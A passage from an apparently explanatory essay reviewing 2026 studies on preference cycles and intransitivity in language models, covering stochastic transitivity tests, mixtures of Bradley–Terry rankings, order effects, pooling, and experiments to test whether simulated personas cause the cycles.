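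The fixed mixture had the best support in most cases, and consistently so for the base models, which lacked the extra training. This result could come from several rankings, but a model that always named the first gamble would also produce it. Song and colleagues added up the answers from both orders, so such a model would pick each gamble in 10 of 20 answers, and choice probabilities of one-half lie at the centre of the polytope. With five gambles, the Bayes factor for such a model would be close to 20 in favour of the mixture, and only about 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. The pooled counts can't show how many of the base models' answers came about this way.

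### Testing one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues set out to show that noise around a single ranking can't explain the inconsistencies. They tested seven open-weight models from five developers, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Besides the jokes and the crash victims, they used two tasks with right answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, for eight conditions in total. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

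Their test measures how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If the rates at which A beats B and B beats C require A to beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, but A does so only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The test has four steps.

1. Score each item by its average share of wins against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' scores into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, provided that a bigger gap never means a lower probability.
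3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and measure the average shortfall in each.
4. Compare these with the shortfall in the model's real answers.

For nearly every model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise would explain. It stayed larger when the team repeated the test within each of the eight conditions, so mixing wordings or orders can't fully explain it.

The size of the excess varied widely, though. For OLMo 3 7B judging crash victims, the typical excess within a condition was 9.2 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The test also uses an item's share of wins to approximate its underlying score. This works best when the scores are close together, so error in the approximation may account for some of the smaller excesses.

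### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ranking, then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture draws one of up to five rankings at random, using fixed weights. With some probability, the answer is then a coin flip, to allow for language models that say they are choosing at random. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry formula, using the drawn ranking's scores. The fitting method favours using few rankings.

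The team reports an "effective" number of rankings, which accounts for their weights. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while two weighted at 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4.

| Model | Crash victims | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
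| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the team's convergence checks. The method found more than one ranking in 19 of the 28 cases, and one or very nearly one in the other nine.

The highest estimates are the least reliable. In tests on artificial data generated from known rankings, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It also could find at most five, so a value of 4.89 could mean that the model's answers don't divide neatly into any small number of rankings.

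Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking of the crash victims, in which it protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues ran the same analysis on human answers to these dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's (a correlation of 0.68). Another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The human answers came from many different people, so finding several rankings suggests that the method can detect a real mixture.

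Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, has two rankings, and neither resembles either of the two main human ones. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. For jokes, Gemma 4 has about three rankings and Gemma 3 has one, so newer models are not always more unified.

### Several rankings of plain facts

The factual tasks make it harder to interpret the rankings as points of view. Four of the seven models gave answers about city populations that took several rankings to explain, and four did so for half-lives. A disagreement about values can't be the reason, because these questions have factual answers.

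Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put it third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York. The ranking with the most weight puts it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings of Louisville are similarly erratic. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, and distinguish it from the plurality of values they see in the moral dilemmas.

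The mixture model can't make that distinction, because it returns scores and weights in both cases. The interpretation depends on knowing that one question has a right answer and the other doesn't. A language model could be confused about crash victims in the same way, for instance by treating "executive" erratically, and the fit would again contain several rankings.

### Predicting choices the method hasn't seen

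Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers for each group using models fitted to the other four. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with or without coin flips added to the single ranking. It improved predictions most on crash victims and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

This result shows that the inconsistencies have a structure that carries over from one pair to another. It does not establish that the structure is a mixture of rankings, because the comparison measures only which of two descriptions is closer to the truth.

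If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.9 each time, no fixed mixture of rankings can reproduce its choices. The best single Bradley–Terry ranking gives all three options the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, for a squared error of 0.16. A mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB can raise the prediction to at most two-thirds, for a squared error of 0.054. The mixture removes about two-thirds of the error even though it is the wrong explanation. If similar cycles ran through many of the 50 items, the mixture could easily predict unseen pairs better than the single ranking too.

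### Testing the mixture itself

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture fits the models' choices. They used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They took six one-sentence descriptions of violations for each principle and sorted them by severity into six blocks, each with one violation of every principle. In the most severe block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The models had to say which of two violations was morally worse. Each block has 21 pairs, and the team treated the two presentation orders separately, so each model produced 12 sets of choice probabilities.

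The five models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. The team read each probability from the first token of the answer, so it couldn't include Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities.

Each set was tested in three ways. The loosest test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires the majority choices to follow one ranking. A stricter version requires the model to follow that ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. The third requires the set to lie inside the linear ordering polytope, as every fixed mixture does. The last column below comes from counting the cycles listed in the team's extended results. Each model has 420 triples.

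| Model | One ranking | One ranking, 90 per cent | Fixed mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 |

Wasson and colleagues present this as a poor performance, and for a moral adviser it may be. But only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of answers to 21 pairs follow a ranking, so chance would produce far fewer than the 36 sets out of 60 that do. Only 39 of the 2,100 triples are cycles, or just under 2 per cent, which is fairly close to what Mazeika and colleagues found. Of the 24 sets that fail the loosest test, 15 fail because of a single triple.

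For the voting explanation to hold, some sets must contain a majority cycle and still fit a mixture. Comparing the results for each set gives this count.

| | Fits a mixture | Doesn't fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices follow one ranking | 13 | 23 |
| Majority choices contain a cycle | 0 | 24 |

The bottom-left cell is empty because every set with a majority cycle also fails the mixture test. A fixed mixture of coherent rankings therefore explains none of these sets as a whole.

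A mixture could still explain some of the 39 cycles. The mixture test applies to all 21 pairs together, so a set can fail because of three principles unrelated to its cycle. Some of the cycles might be weak enough to satisfy the triangle inequality on their own. The team has published its choice probabilities, so anyone could check by adding three of them for each cycle.

### A test with no room for small errors

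The polytope test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.9. A fixed mixture with the first two probabilities would have to put A above C at least 98 per cent of the time, so these choices fail the test, even though most people would call them consistent.

Eight sets followed one ranking 90 per cent of the time on every pair, and at least three of them failed the mixture test, two from GPT-5.2 and one from Llama 4. These are some of the most orderly choices in the study, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of incoherence, but they do show that the probabilities aren't those of a fixed mixture.

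Reading probabilities from the model makes the test even stricter. Regenwetter and colleagues had 20 answers per pair when they tested students and allowed for sampling error, so a student with the probabilities above would very likely have passed. Wasson and colleagues had no sampling error to allow for, and they counted any excess beyond a numerical tolerance as a failure. Their 13 out of 60 therefore can't be compared with the students' 52 out of 54 to show how language models differ from people.

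The same strictness may help to explain why only chat and instruct models failed in the Llama experiments. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training caused the failures, perhaps by making the answers more variable. If it instead made the models more decisive, it would have moved their choices from the centre of the polytope, where almost any set of choices passes, towards the edges, where small irregularities can cause a failure.

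### When the order of presentation decides

Swapping the order of the two violations in a pair changed either the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, though order shouldn't affect which violation is worse. Some changes were slight, but others nearly reversed the ranking. In one order, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst violation in its block. In the other, it ranked quickly cancelling a blind date as the worst and running over the squirrel as the second least bad, after eating pizza off a corpse.

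Mazeika and colleagues explain order effects as indifference, which is reasonable for close calls like $3,000 against a car. But it is hard to believe that Grok was indifferent between all of these. A strong bias towards one position is more plausible. If the pairs follow the order of a single list, a model that always names the first violation will appear to rank all seven principles perfectly, and will pass all three tests without comparing any of them.

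This casts some doubt on the 13 successes. Grok's three successes all come from the reversed order, and in all three, physical care ranks last or second from last. In the original order, no model ranked physical care last.

### How pooling makes choices look coherent

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many researchers routinely do, and most of the incoherence disappeared. Four of the five models now followed one ranking and also fitted a mixture, while Llama 4 still failed. All four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

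This happens because the polytope is convex. Averaging points inside it always gives another point inside, but points outside it on opposite sides can also average to a point inside. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.9 in one presentation order and 0.1 in the other. It has a strong cycle in each order, in opposite directions, but the averages are all 0.5, which fits a mixture perfectly.

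The team adds that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual sets. This is wrong for GPT-5.2, whose pooled ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth severity block, in both orders. The warning about pooling still stands, but a pooled ranking is sometimes one the model actually gave.

Pooling can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of choices, shown here as probabilities around the cycle.

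| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.85 |

The majority choices in the first set follow the ranking ABC, and those in the second follow BCA. Averaging the two sets gives a majority cycle, which also satisfies the triangle inequality because its sum is below 2. The voting explanation predicts this pattern, but here the researcher produced it by combining two conditions that could have been kept separate.

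This matters for the rankings that Chawla and colleagues infer. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity within each condition, but their main data set combines all four wordings and both orders. If a model ranks jokes differently when told to act as a professional comedian, fitting a mixture to the combined answers may produce two rankings. Both would be real, but the model would have switched between them because the researcher changed the prompt, and it might never mix them in response to a single prompt.

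Like Wasson and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues warn against averages, because two models can have similar overall rankings of the crash victims while some of their underlying rankings disagree. Chawla and colleagues think the average hides several coherent rankings, while Wasson and colleagues think it hides a lack of coherence.

### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a problem for a single ranking. Strong stochastic transitivity is easy to violate without any cycle, and one ranking can do it if some items are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The utility of A varies a lot from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have standard deviations of only 0.5. If the variation is normally distributed, as in the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, the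 choice probabilities are:

- A over B: 0.63
- B over C: 0.92
- A over C: 0.74

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92 per cent of the time, and A falls 18 percentage points short. The majority choices still follow the ranking ABC, as they always will in this kind of model, because the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues say that their test rules out only a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item. They list the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues among the models it rules out, but that model gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so the test does not rule it out.

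Noise that differs between items also looks a lot like structured confusion. If DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of Denver's size is very noisy, Denver will behave like option A in the example, sometimes beating large cities and sometimes losing to small ones. A mixture model can imitate this by placing Denver near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another. A fairer test would compare the mixture with a single ranking that has a separate noise level for each item. Those noise levels add about as many adjustable parameters as a second ranking does, so the two models would be similarly flexible.

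The team's own results show that a model can fail the test without having several rankings. In all nine cases where the mixture method found about one ranking, the model's choices still failed the test within every condition. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the method found a single ranking, yet the excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest in the study. For Gemma 4 on the crash victims, the excess shortfall was 3.3 points. One evenly noisy ranking doesn't explain those choices, and adding more rankings didn't help.

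Unequal noise of this kind can't explain the cycle that gpt-oss-20b produced with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. That is a majority cycle, which a single ranking with independent, normally distributed noise can't produce. But it is one example out of 19,600 triples, and the published results report shortfalls, not the number of triples that cycle. So the study doesn't establish the frequency of the majority cycles that the voting explanation was meant to explain.

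The teams also studied different models. Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models small enough to question millions of times, while most of the models Wasson and colleagues tested were commercial. Only the task about crash victims resembles the one about moral violations, and even there one team asked whom to sacrifice while the other asked which act was worse.

The format of the answers may matter more than either. Wasson and colleagues took the first token with no reasoning before it, while several of the models in the other study reasoned at length before choosing. A model that writes out its reasoning, unlike one that answers immediately, might base its whole choice on one consideration, such as the victims' ages, and then on a different one the next time. Its answers would then look like random draws from several rankings.

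Reasoning might also make choices more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found that language models widely violate the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but do substantially better when they spend more tokens on reasoning. If so, the five models might have passed more tests with reasoning switched on. But reasoning does not guarantee a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B reasoned before answering and still needed more than one ranking on every task, as did OLMo 3 7B on three of the four.

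### Running both tests on the same choices

Researchers can apply both methods to the same data, because the two are mathematically connected. A Bradley–Terry model gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random amount, drawn from a particular distribution, to each option's score and picking the option with the higher total. If you draw those amounts for all the options at once, the totals rank the options. A single Bradley–Terry model is therefore a fixed mixture of coherent rankings, with most of the weight on rankings close to the order of its scores. A coin flip is also a mixture, with equal weight on every ranking. Averaging mixtures gives another mixture, so every model that Chawla and colleagues fitted lies inside the polytope.

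So if a model's true choice probabilities fall outside the polytope, as they do for 47 of the 60 sets of moral choices, no Bradley–Terry mixture can reproduce them, however many rankings it has. A mixture might still come closer to them than a single ranking does, in which case both teams would be right about the same data.

The 50-item data are better for this test. With seven moral principles, a mixture of just two rankings has 15 adjustable numbers to fit 21 probabilities, so a good fit would be weak evidence for the mixture. With 50 items, each task has 1,225 probabilities. Researchers could check the triangle inequality on every triple within a single wording and order, allowing for sampling error, and see whether the majority cycles that remain are weak enough for a mixture to produce.

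The runaway car would be a good first case to test. Chawla and colleagues say that gpt-oss-20b "strongly" selects the old woman over the athlete. If that means 90 per cent of the time, the probabilities of the other two choices in the cycle can add up to at most 1.1 under this pattern, so the model would have to be close to undecided about both.

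## How could personas be told apart from other causes of cycles?

The most direct method is to fix the model's persona and see whether the cycle disappears. If personas cause a cycle, each persona should rank the options coherently on its own, and combining their choices should reproduce the cycle. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run this whole experiment, though several have done parts of it.

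The rankings that Chawla and colleagues infer can't take its place. Each is a list of scores that helps to predict one kind of choice, whereas a persona has traits that affect many kinds. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings lack independent validation, and they suggest looking for matching themes in the models' written reasoning or matching patterns in their internal activity. Until someone does, at least five other causes of the cycles are possible.

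### A habit of picking the first option

Suppose a model's Bradley–Terry scores for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so it slightly prefers A to B and B to C. It also favours whichever option comes first, as if that option's score were 1 point higher. The researcher lists the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, and then reverses each pair.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as A–B, B–C, C–A | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
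| Listed as B–A, C–B, A–C | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The first row is a cycle, and the second is a cycle in the opposite direction. The average follows the ranking ABC. With the pairs listed this way, a cycle appears whenever the bonus for being listed first is larger than the gap between the best and worst options, so nearly tied options are the most vulnerable to cycles. Here the gap is 0.4.

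A cycle that reverses when the order changes is the sign of this habit. Averaging across orders can hide the reversal, so it is better to report each order separately. Wasson and colleagues found large order effects in their models, so this is the first cause to check.

### Options that are nearly equal

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a single baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges' preferences were not transitive, so the final ranking depended on the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

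Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, cite that study's further finding that violations are more common when the answers are close in quality. Chance alone would have this effect. If a model has no preference among three options and picks at random, asking it to choose 20 times per pair will produce a majority cycle 14 per cent of the time. With 1,000 choices per pair, this rises to 23 per cent because exact ties become rarer.

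Asking more often therefore doesn't get rid of these cycles, but it brings the estimated choice probabilities closer to one half. Repeating the experiment also helps, because with 20 answers per pair, a second round would show a cycle in the same direction only 7 per cent of the time. Neither check works with greedy decoding, which turns a probability of 0.501 into a certainty and returns the same cycle in every round.

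The voting explanation also predicts cycles among close options, since personas that disagree will often be almost evenly split. The two explanations predict different results when the persona is fixed. If the model is indifferent, its choice probabilities should stay near one half whichever of its usual personas answers, but if its personas disagree, the probabilities should move towards 0 for some of them and towards 1 for others.

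### One chooser with several criteria

The chooser described earlier, who switches between going by the prize and going by the chance of winning, produces a steady cycle. Reversing the order or repeating the questions should not remove it.

If the model makes each choice around the cycle 90 per cent of the time, no fixed mixture of coherent rankings can be the cause. A weaker cycle, with probabilities of 0.6, is harder to classify, because a single chooser who unreliably applies a rule that produces the cycle could also show this pattern. If such a rule is the cause, the cycle should still appear when the persona is held fixed.

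Removing one of the criteria may not show whether a cycle comes from several personas or from a single chooser with several criteria. The athlete, the executive and the old woman in gpt-oss-20b's cycle differ in age, sex and occupation. If the cycle stopped when all three were the same age, that could be because a single chooser had lost a criterion or because several personas had lost something to disagree about.

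### Noise that affects several options at once

Random variation can violate strong stochastic transitivity in a model with one ranking and no personas, because it can affect similar options together. Suppose jokes B and C are puns, A isn't, and the model's taste for puns varies from one answer to the next. B and C then rise and fall together, so B beats C reliably even though A's results against both are erratic. Suppose also that the average utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the noise is normally distributed, with plausible standard deviations of 1 for A, 1 for the shared taste for puns and 0.2 for each pun separately. A then beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C 96 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 76 per cent of the time, which is a large violation.

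Chawla and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of rankings without modelling the correlations explicitly. If the noise is normally distributed, a majority cycle must come from a mixture, because a single ranking can't produce one however strong the correlations are.

If the noise can take any form, however, the two descriptions are equivalent. Drawing one of the hiring committee's three rankings at random and giving its first, second and third candidates 2, 1 and 0 points is the same as starting all three candidates at 1 point and adding correlated noise. Choices between these options alone can't distinguish the two descriptions.

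Answers to unrelated questions might help distinguish personas from other causes of cycles. A passing taste for puns needn't affect how a model chooses between gambles, but if a persona is behind the taste, its other traits should show in other choices too. A researcher could ask about jokes and then about gambles in the same conversation, and check whether the answers about jokes predict the answers about gambles.

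### Confusion about particular items

DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver erratically among US cities. Chawla and colleagues report that 13.8 per cent of the triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. But Denver appears in only 6 per cent of all triples, so leaving it out would lower the average to about 5.2 per cent. The erratic placing of Denver therefore explains little of the total, though erratic placing of other cities may also contribute.

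If confusion is the cause, the violations should cluster around a few items and disappear when the researcher supplies the missing fact, such as Denver's population. Moral dilemmas have no such fact to supply, but the researcher can describe the options more fully. If adding a sentence about the executive's job ends the cycle, the model was probably interpreting "executive" differently from one pair to the next.

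### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested preferences with options that have an obvious order. They took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. One of these "ladders" runs from a human feeling "a faint flicker of contentment", through being happy for ten minutes, to happiness more intense than any they have known. The team kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed checks by GPT-5.5.

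They then compared each of the seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. Each comparison took 20 trials, 10 in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome over one alternative as the ladder outcome improved.

A coherent chooser's curve should never fall. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers mild happiness to the alligator, the alligator to ordinary happiness, and, when asked directly, ordinary happiness to mild happiness. The team's measure counts any fall in the curve as a failure, even one from 0.50 to 0.48, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

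Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. For the six models the team tested both with and without reasoning, the percentages of curves that passed were as follows.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
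| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably but made GLM-4.5 worse. The scores should be read cautiously because a completely flat curve counts as a pass. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of Opus 4.6's curves passed, but only 58.0 per cent had a statistically significant upward trend. At least 22 per cent of the curves therefore passed without such a trend, perhaps because the alternative was so good or so bad that improving the outcome made no difference.

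A fixed mixture of personas has trouble explaining the falls. If every persona prefers the better version of an outcome to the worse one, then any persona that chooses the worse version over the alligator must also choose the better version over the alligator. Improving the outcome can therefore raise its support but not lower it, whether the model samples one persona or follows the majority. A real fall requires a persona that prefers less happiness to more, persona weights that change with the wording, or a cause unrelated to personas.

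Wording could well be the cause. In the happiness ladder, the middle version is the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the other six are longer and more descriptive. GLM-4.5's preference for human happiness over the alligator fell at two steps up the ladder, one of which was the step to this short sentence.

### Does a base model contain many personas?

Ajayi and colleagues also tested a base version of GLM-4.5, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves passed, compared with 79.5 per cent for the post-trained version without reasoning. The team's online presentation, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, says the result strongly supports the view that base models are "superpositions of many possible personas", from which post-training selects. This conclusion, which the paper's own discussion leaves out, would fit the persona selection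 model.

A simpler explanation is that the base model never learned to answer forced choices, so irrelevant details of the wording push its answers up and down. The team's other measures fit this well. The base model's curves had a significant upward trend in 87.4 per cent of cases, compared with 79.1 per cent for the post-trained version. A curve that moves in only one direction accounted, on average, for 96 per cent of the variation in the base model's choices. Most of the base model's curves must rise, because the trend test counts only upward trends, although the paper's appendix suggests that the model has a strong trend in the wrong direction.

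They rise with small dips, and these dips lower the pass rate sharply because all six steps have to go the right way. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 10.1 per cent would mean that each step went the right way about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the post-trained version.

Part of the gap may also come from how the models were measured. The team scored the base model from its probabilities but counted the post-trained models' answers at a temperature of zero. Two counts, each out of 20, often tie, and a tie passes. If the base model's probabilities went into the curves directly, ties would be very rare and even the slightest dip would fail.

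The superposition view also makes the wrong prediction here unless the personas' weights change with the wording. If a base model is a crowd of personas that each start to prefer the human's happiness to the alligator at a different level, averaging them gives a smooth curve that never falls. A superposition therefore fits the steady rise, but one noisy ranking fits it equally well, and neither explains the dips. Post-training doesn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-5.4 Nano passed only 25.3 per cent of the time with reasoning off.

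Scoring both versions of GLM-4.5 from their probabilities would make the comparison fairer. Rewording each outcome several times and averaging the results would show how much of the unevenness comes from wording. To test for personas, a researcher could put a passage by a clearly characterised author before each question. If uncertainty about the persona causes the dips, such a passage should remove more of them than a neutral one of the same length.

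### Fixing the persona

A full test of the persona account would have four steps.

1. **Fix each persona.** Choose the personas before looking at any cycles, and induce them with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or by activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity.
2. **Test each persona alone.** Ask it about every pair in both orders and check that its choices are transitive.
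3. **Measure the weights.** Ask the model other questions without fixing a persona, and find the weights that best reproduce its answers. This reverses the earlier calculation for the pensioner and the gambler, which started from the weights.
4. **Predict the pooled choices.** Combine the personas' choice probabilities using these weights, and compare the result with the ordinary model's choices on the original pairs.

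Suppose three personas with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each follows its ranking 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary model should choose A over B with probability 0.68, B over C with probability 0.68, and C over A with probability 0.59. If the model instead makes each of these choices 90 per cent of the time, the personas may exist but don't explain the cycle. The predictions also have to be right about the triples that don't cycle, and they should be more accurate than those of the five rival explanations.

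For testing whether personas cause a cycle, a prompt that gives a biography and never mentions the options or how to choose between them would be better than one that states preferences. A prompt that says "you care only about money" also gives the model a criterion, so it would also remove a cycle caused by a single chooser switching between criteria. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 personas of this sort, whose prompts state how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. These prompts suit that study's purpose, which is to check whether a model adopts the preferences it has been given.

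Gilg and colleagues have come closest to the first two steps. They measured preferences over 500 tasks for Gemma-3-27B under 15 persona prompts and with no prompt. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the model's preferences (a correlation of 0.975 with the no-prompt results), so having a prompt has little effect by itself. But their method assumes that each persona's choices are transitive, and they didn't test whether a weighted combination of the personas reproduces the ordinary model's choices.

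A persona may also be incoherent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to judge how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two of these amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The team found large and persistent inconsistencies, even though each question concerned one person. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, and a model that plays the person might be more consistent.

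Steering can select a persona only if it uses a suitable direction. Gilg and colleagues found a "preference vector" in Gemma's internal activity and added it to the text of one task while subtracting it from the other. Across six personas, this moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5 to about 95 per cent. The vector changes how attractive a task is to whichever persona is active, so it can't be used to select a persona. Gilg and colleagues cite two more suitable lines of work. Chen and colleagues extracted persona vectors for particular traits, and Lu and colleagues identified an "assistant axis" connected with the default persona.

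### Personas along a single line

Steering also allows a control in which majority cycles are impossible, as they are with single-peaked preferences. Suppose a researcher steers a model by different amounts along one direction, from very cautious to very bold, and each step changes the gap in utility between any two options by a constant amount. For any pair, all the personas that prefer one option then lie on one side of some point on the line. With an odd number of equally weighted personas, any majority must include the middle one, so the majority always agrees with that persona, whose ranking is coherent.

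If pooling such personas still produced a clear cycle, either some of them would be incoherent on their own or the steering would be changing them in a more complicated way than moving them along a line.

Majority cycles require personas that differ in more than one respect, and Gemma's appear to. Gilg and colleagues found that the two most important dimensions accounted for only 52 per cent of the variation in preferences across their 16 conditions. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, but a single dimension is unlikely to capture the differences. Cycles are therefore possible, but this finding doesn't show that any occur.

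### Asking all three questions in one conversation

Researchers can also look for personas without inducing any. They can ask about A and B, B and C, and C and A in one conversation, repeat this many times at a temperature of 1, and compare the results with answers from separate conversations. If a persona usually lasts for a whole conversation, few individual conversations should contain a cycle, even if the totals across conversations do. A single chooser that switches between criteria should produce the same cycle whether the questions are asked in one conversation or in separate ones.

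Pokharel and colleagues similarly distinguish consistency within a run, meaning one complete round of comparisons, from variation between runs. A method that shuffles the candidates and then answers every question from the shuffled list never produces a cycle, but gives a different ranking each time. A method with a fixed cycle repeats that cycle in every run. In their tests on homelessness services and emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't imply a stable ranking.

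Finding fewer cycles in a single conversation would not be enough to show that a model has personas, because its earlier answers are in its context. If training has made the model avoid contradicting itself, it will produce fewer cycles with or without personas.

Some conversations can separate the two explanations. Suppose the only personas are ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal weights, and the model has chosen A over B and C over B. Transitivity allows either choice between A and C, so a model that merely avoids contradictions should choose C over A at its usual rate of two-thirds. But only CAB fits both earlier choices, so a model that keeps its persona should choose C over A every time.

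Real personas would be less reliable, and a one-letter answer may be too short to keep the same persona in place. Letting the model write a sentence or two with each choice would help. The researcher could also begin each conversation with a question on a different subject that the personas answer differently, and then ask about only one pair. If the first answer predicted the choice in the way the personas do, consistency with earlier choices couldn't be the reason, because there would be none.

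## If every part is coherent, where is the error?

Suppose a researcher ran the full persona experiment on the runaway-car dilemma and found that gpt-oss-20b simulates three personas, each with a coherent ranking of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, and that their combined choices reproduce the cycle. That would explain the cycle, but it would leave open whether anything had gone wrong and what a developer should fix.

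The error could be in the personas, the rule that combines them, the way a prompt selects among them, the training that left several in place, or the way the researcher pooled the answers. Each of these needs a different fix. More training, for example, won't help if the error is in the researcher's pooling.

### Lapses and missing abilities

Noam Chomsky's work on grammar introduced a distinction between performance errors, which are lapses by someone who has the ability in question, and capacity failures, in which the ability itself is missing. Psychologists usually call the second kind competence errors. *Reason and Rationality* illustrates the distinction with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." Most people reject this as ungrammatical, yet it follows the rules of English and means that the price of the thing he wanted would buy something amazing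 in Germany. Rejecting it is a performance error, because English speakers know the rules but their short-term memory can't cope with the nesting.

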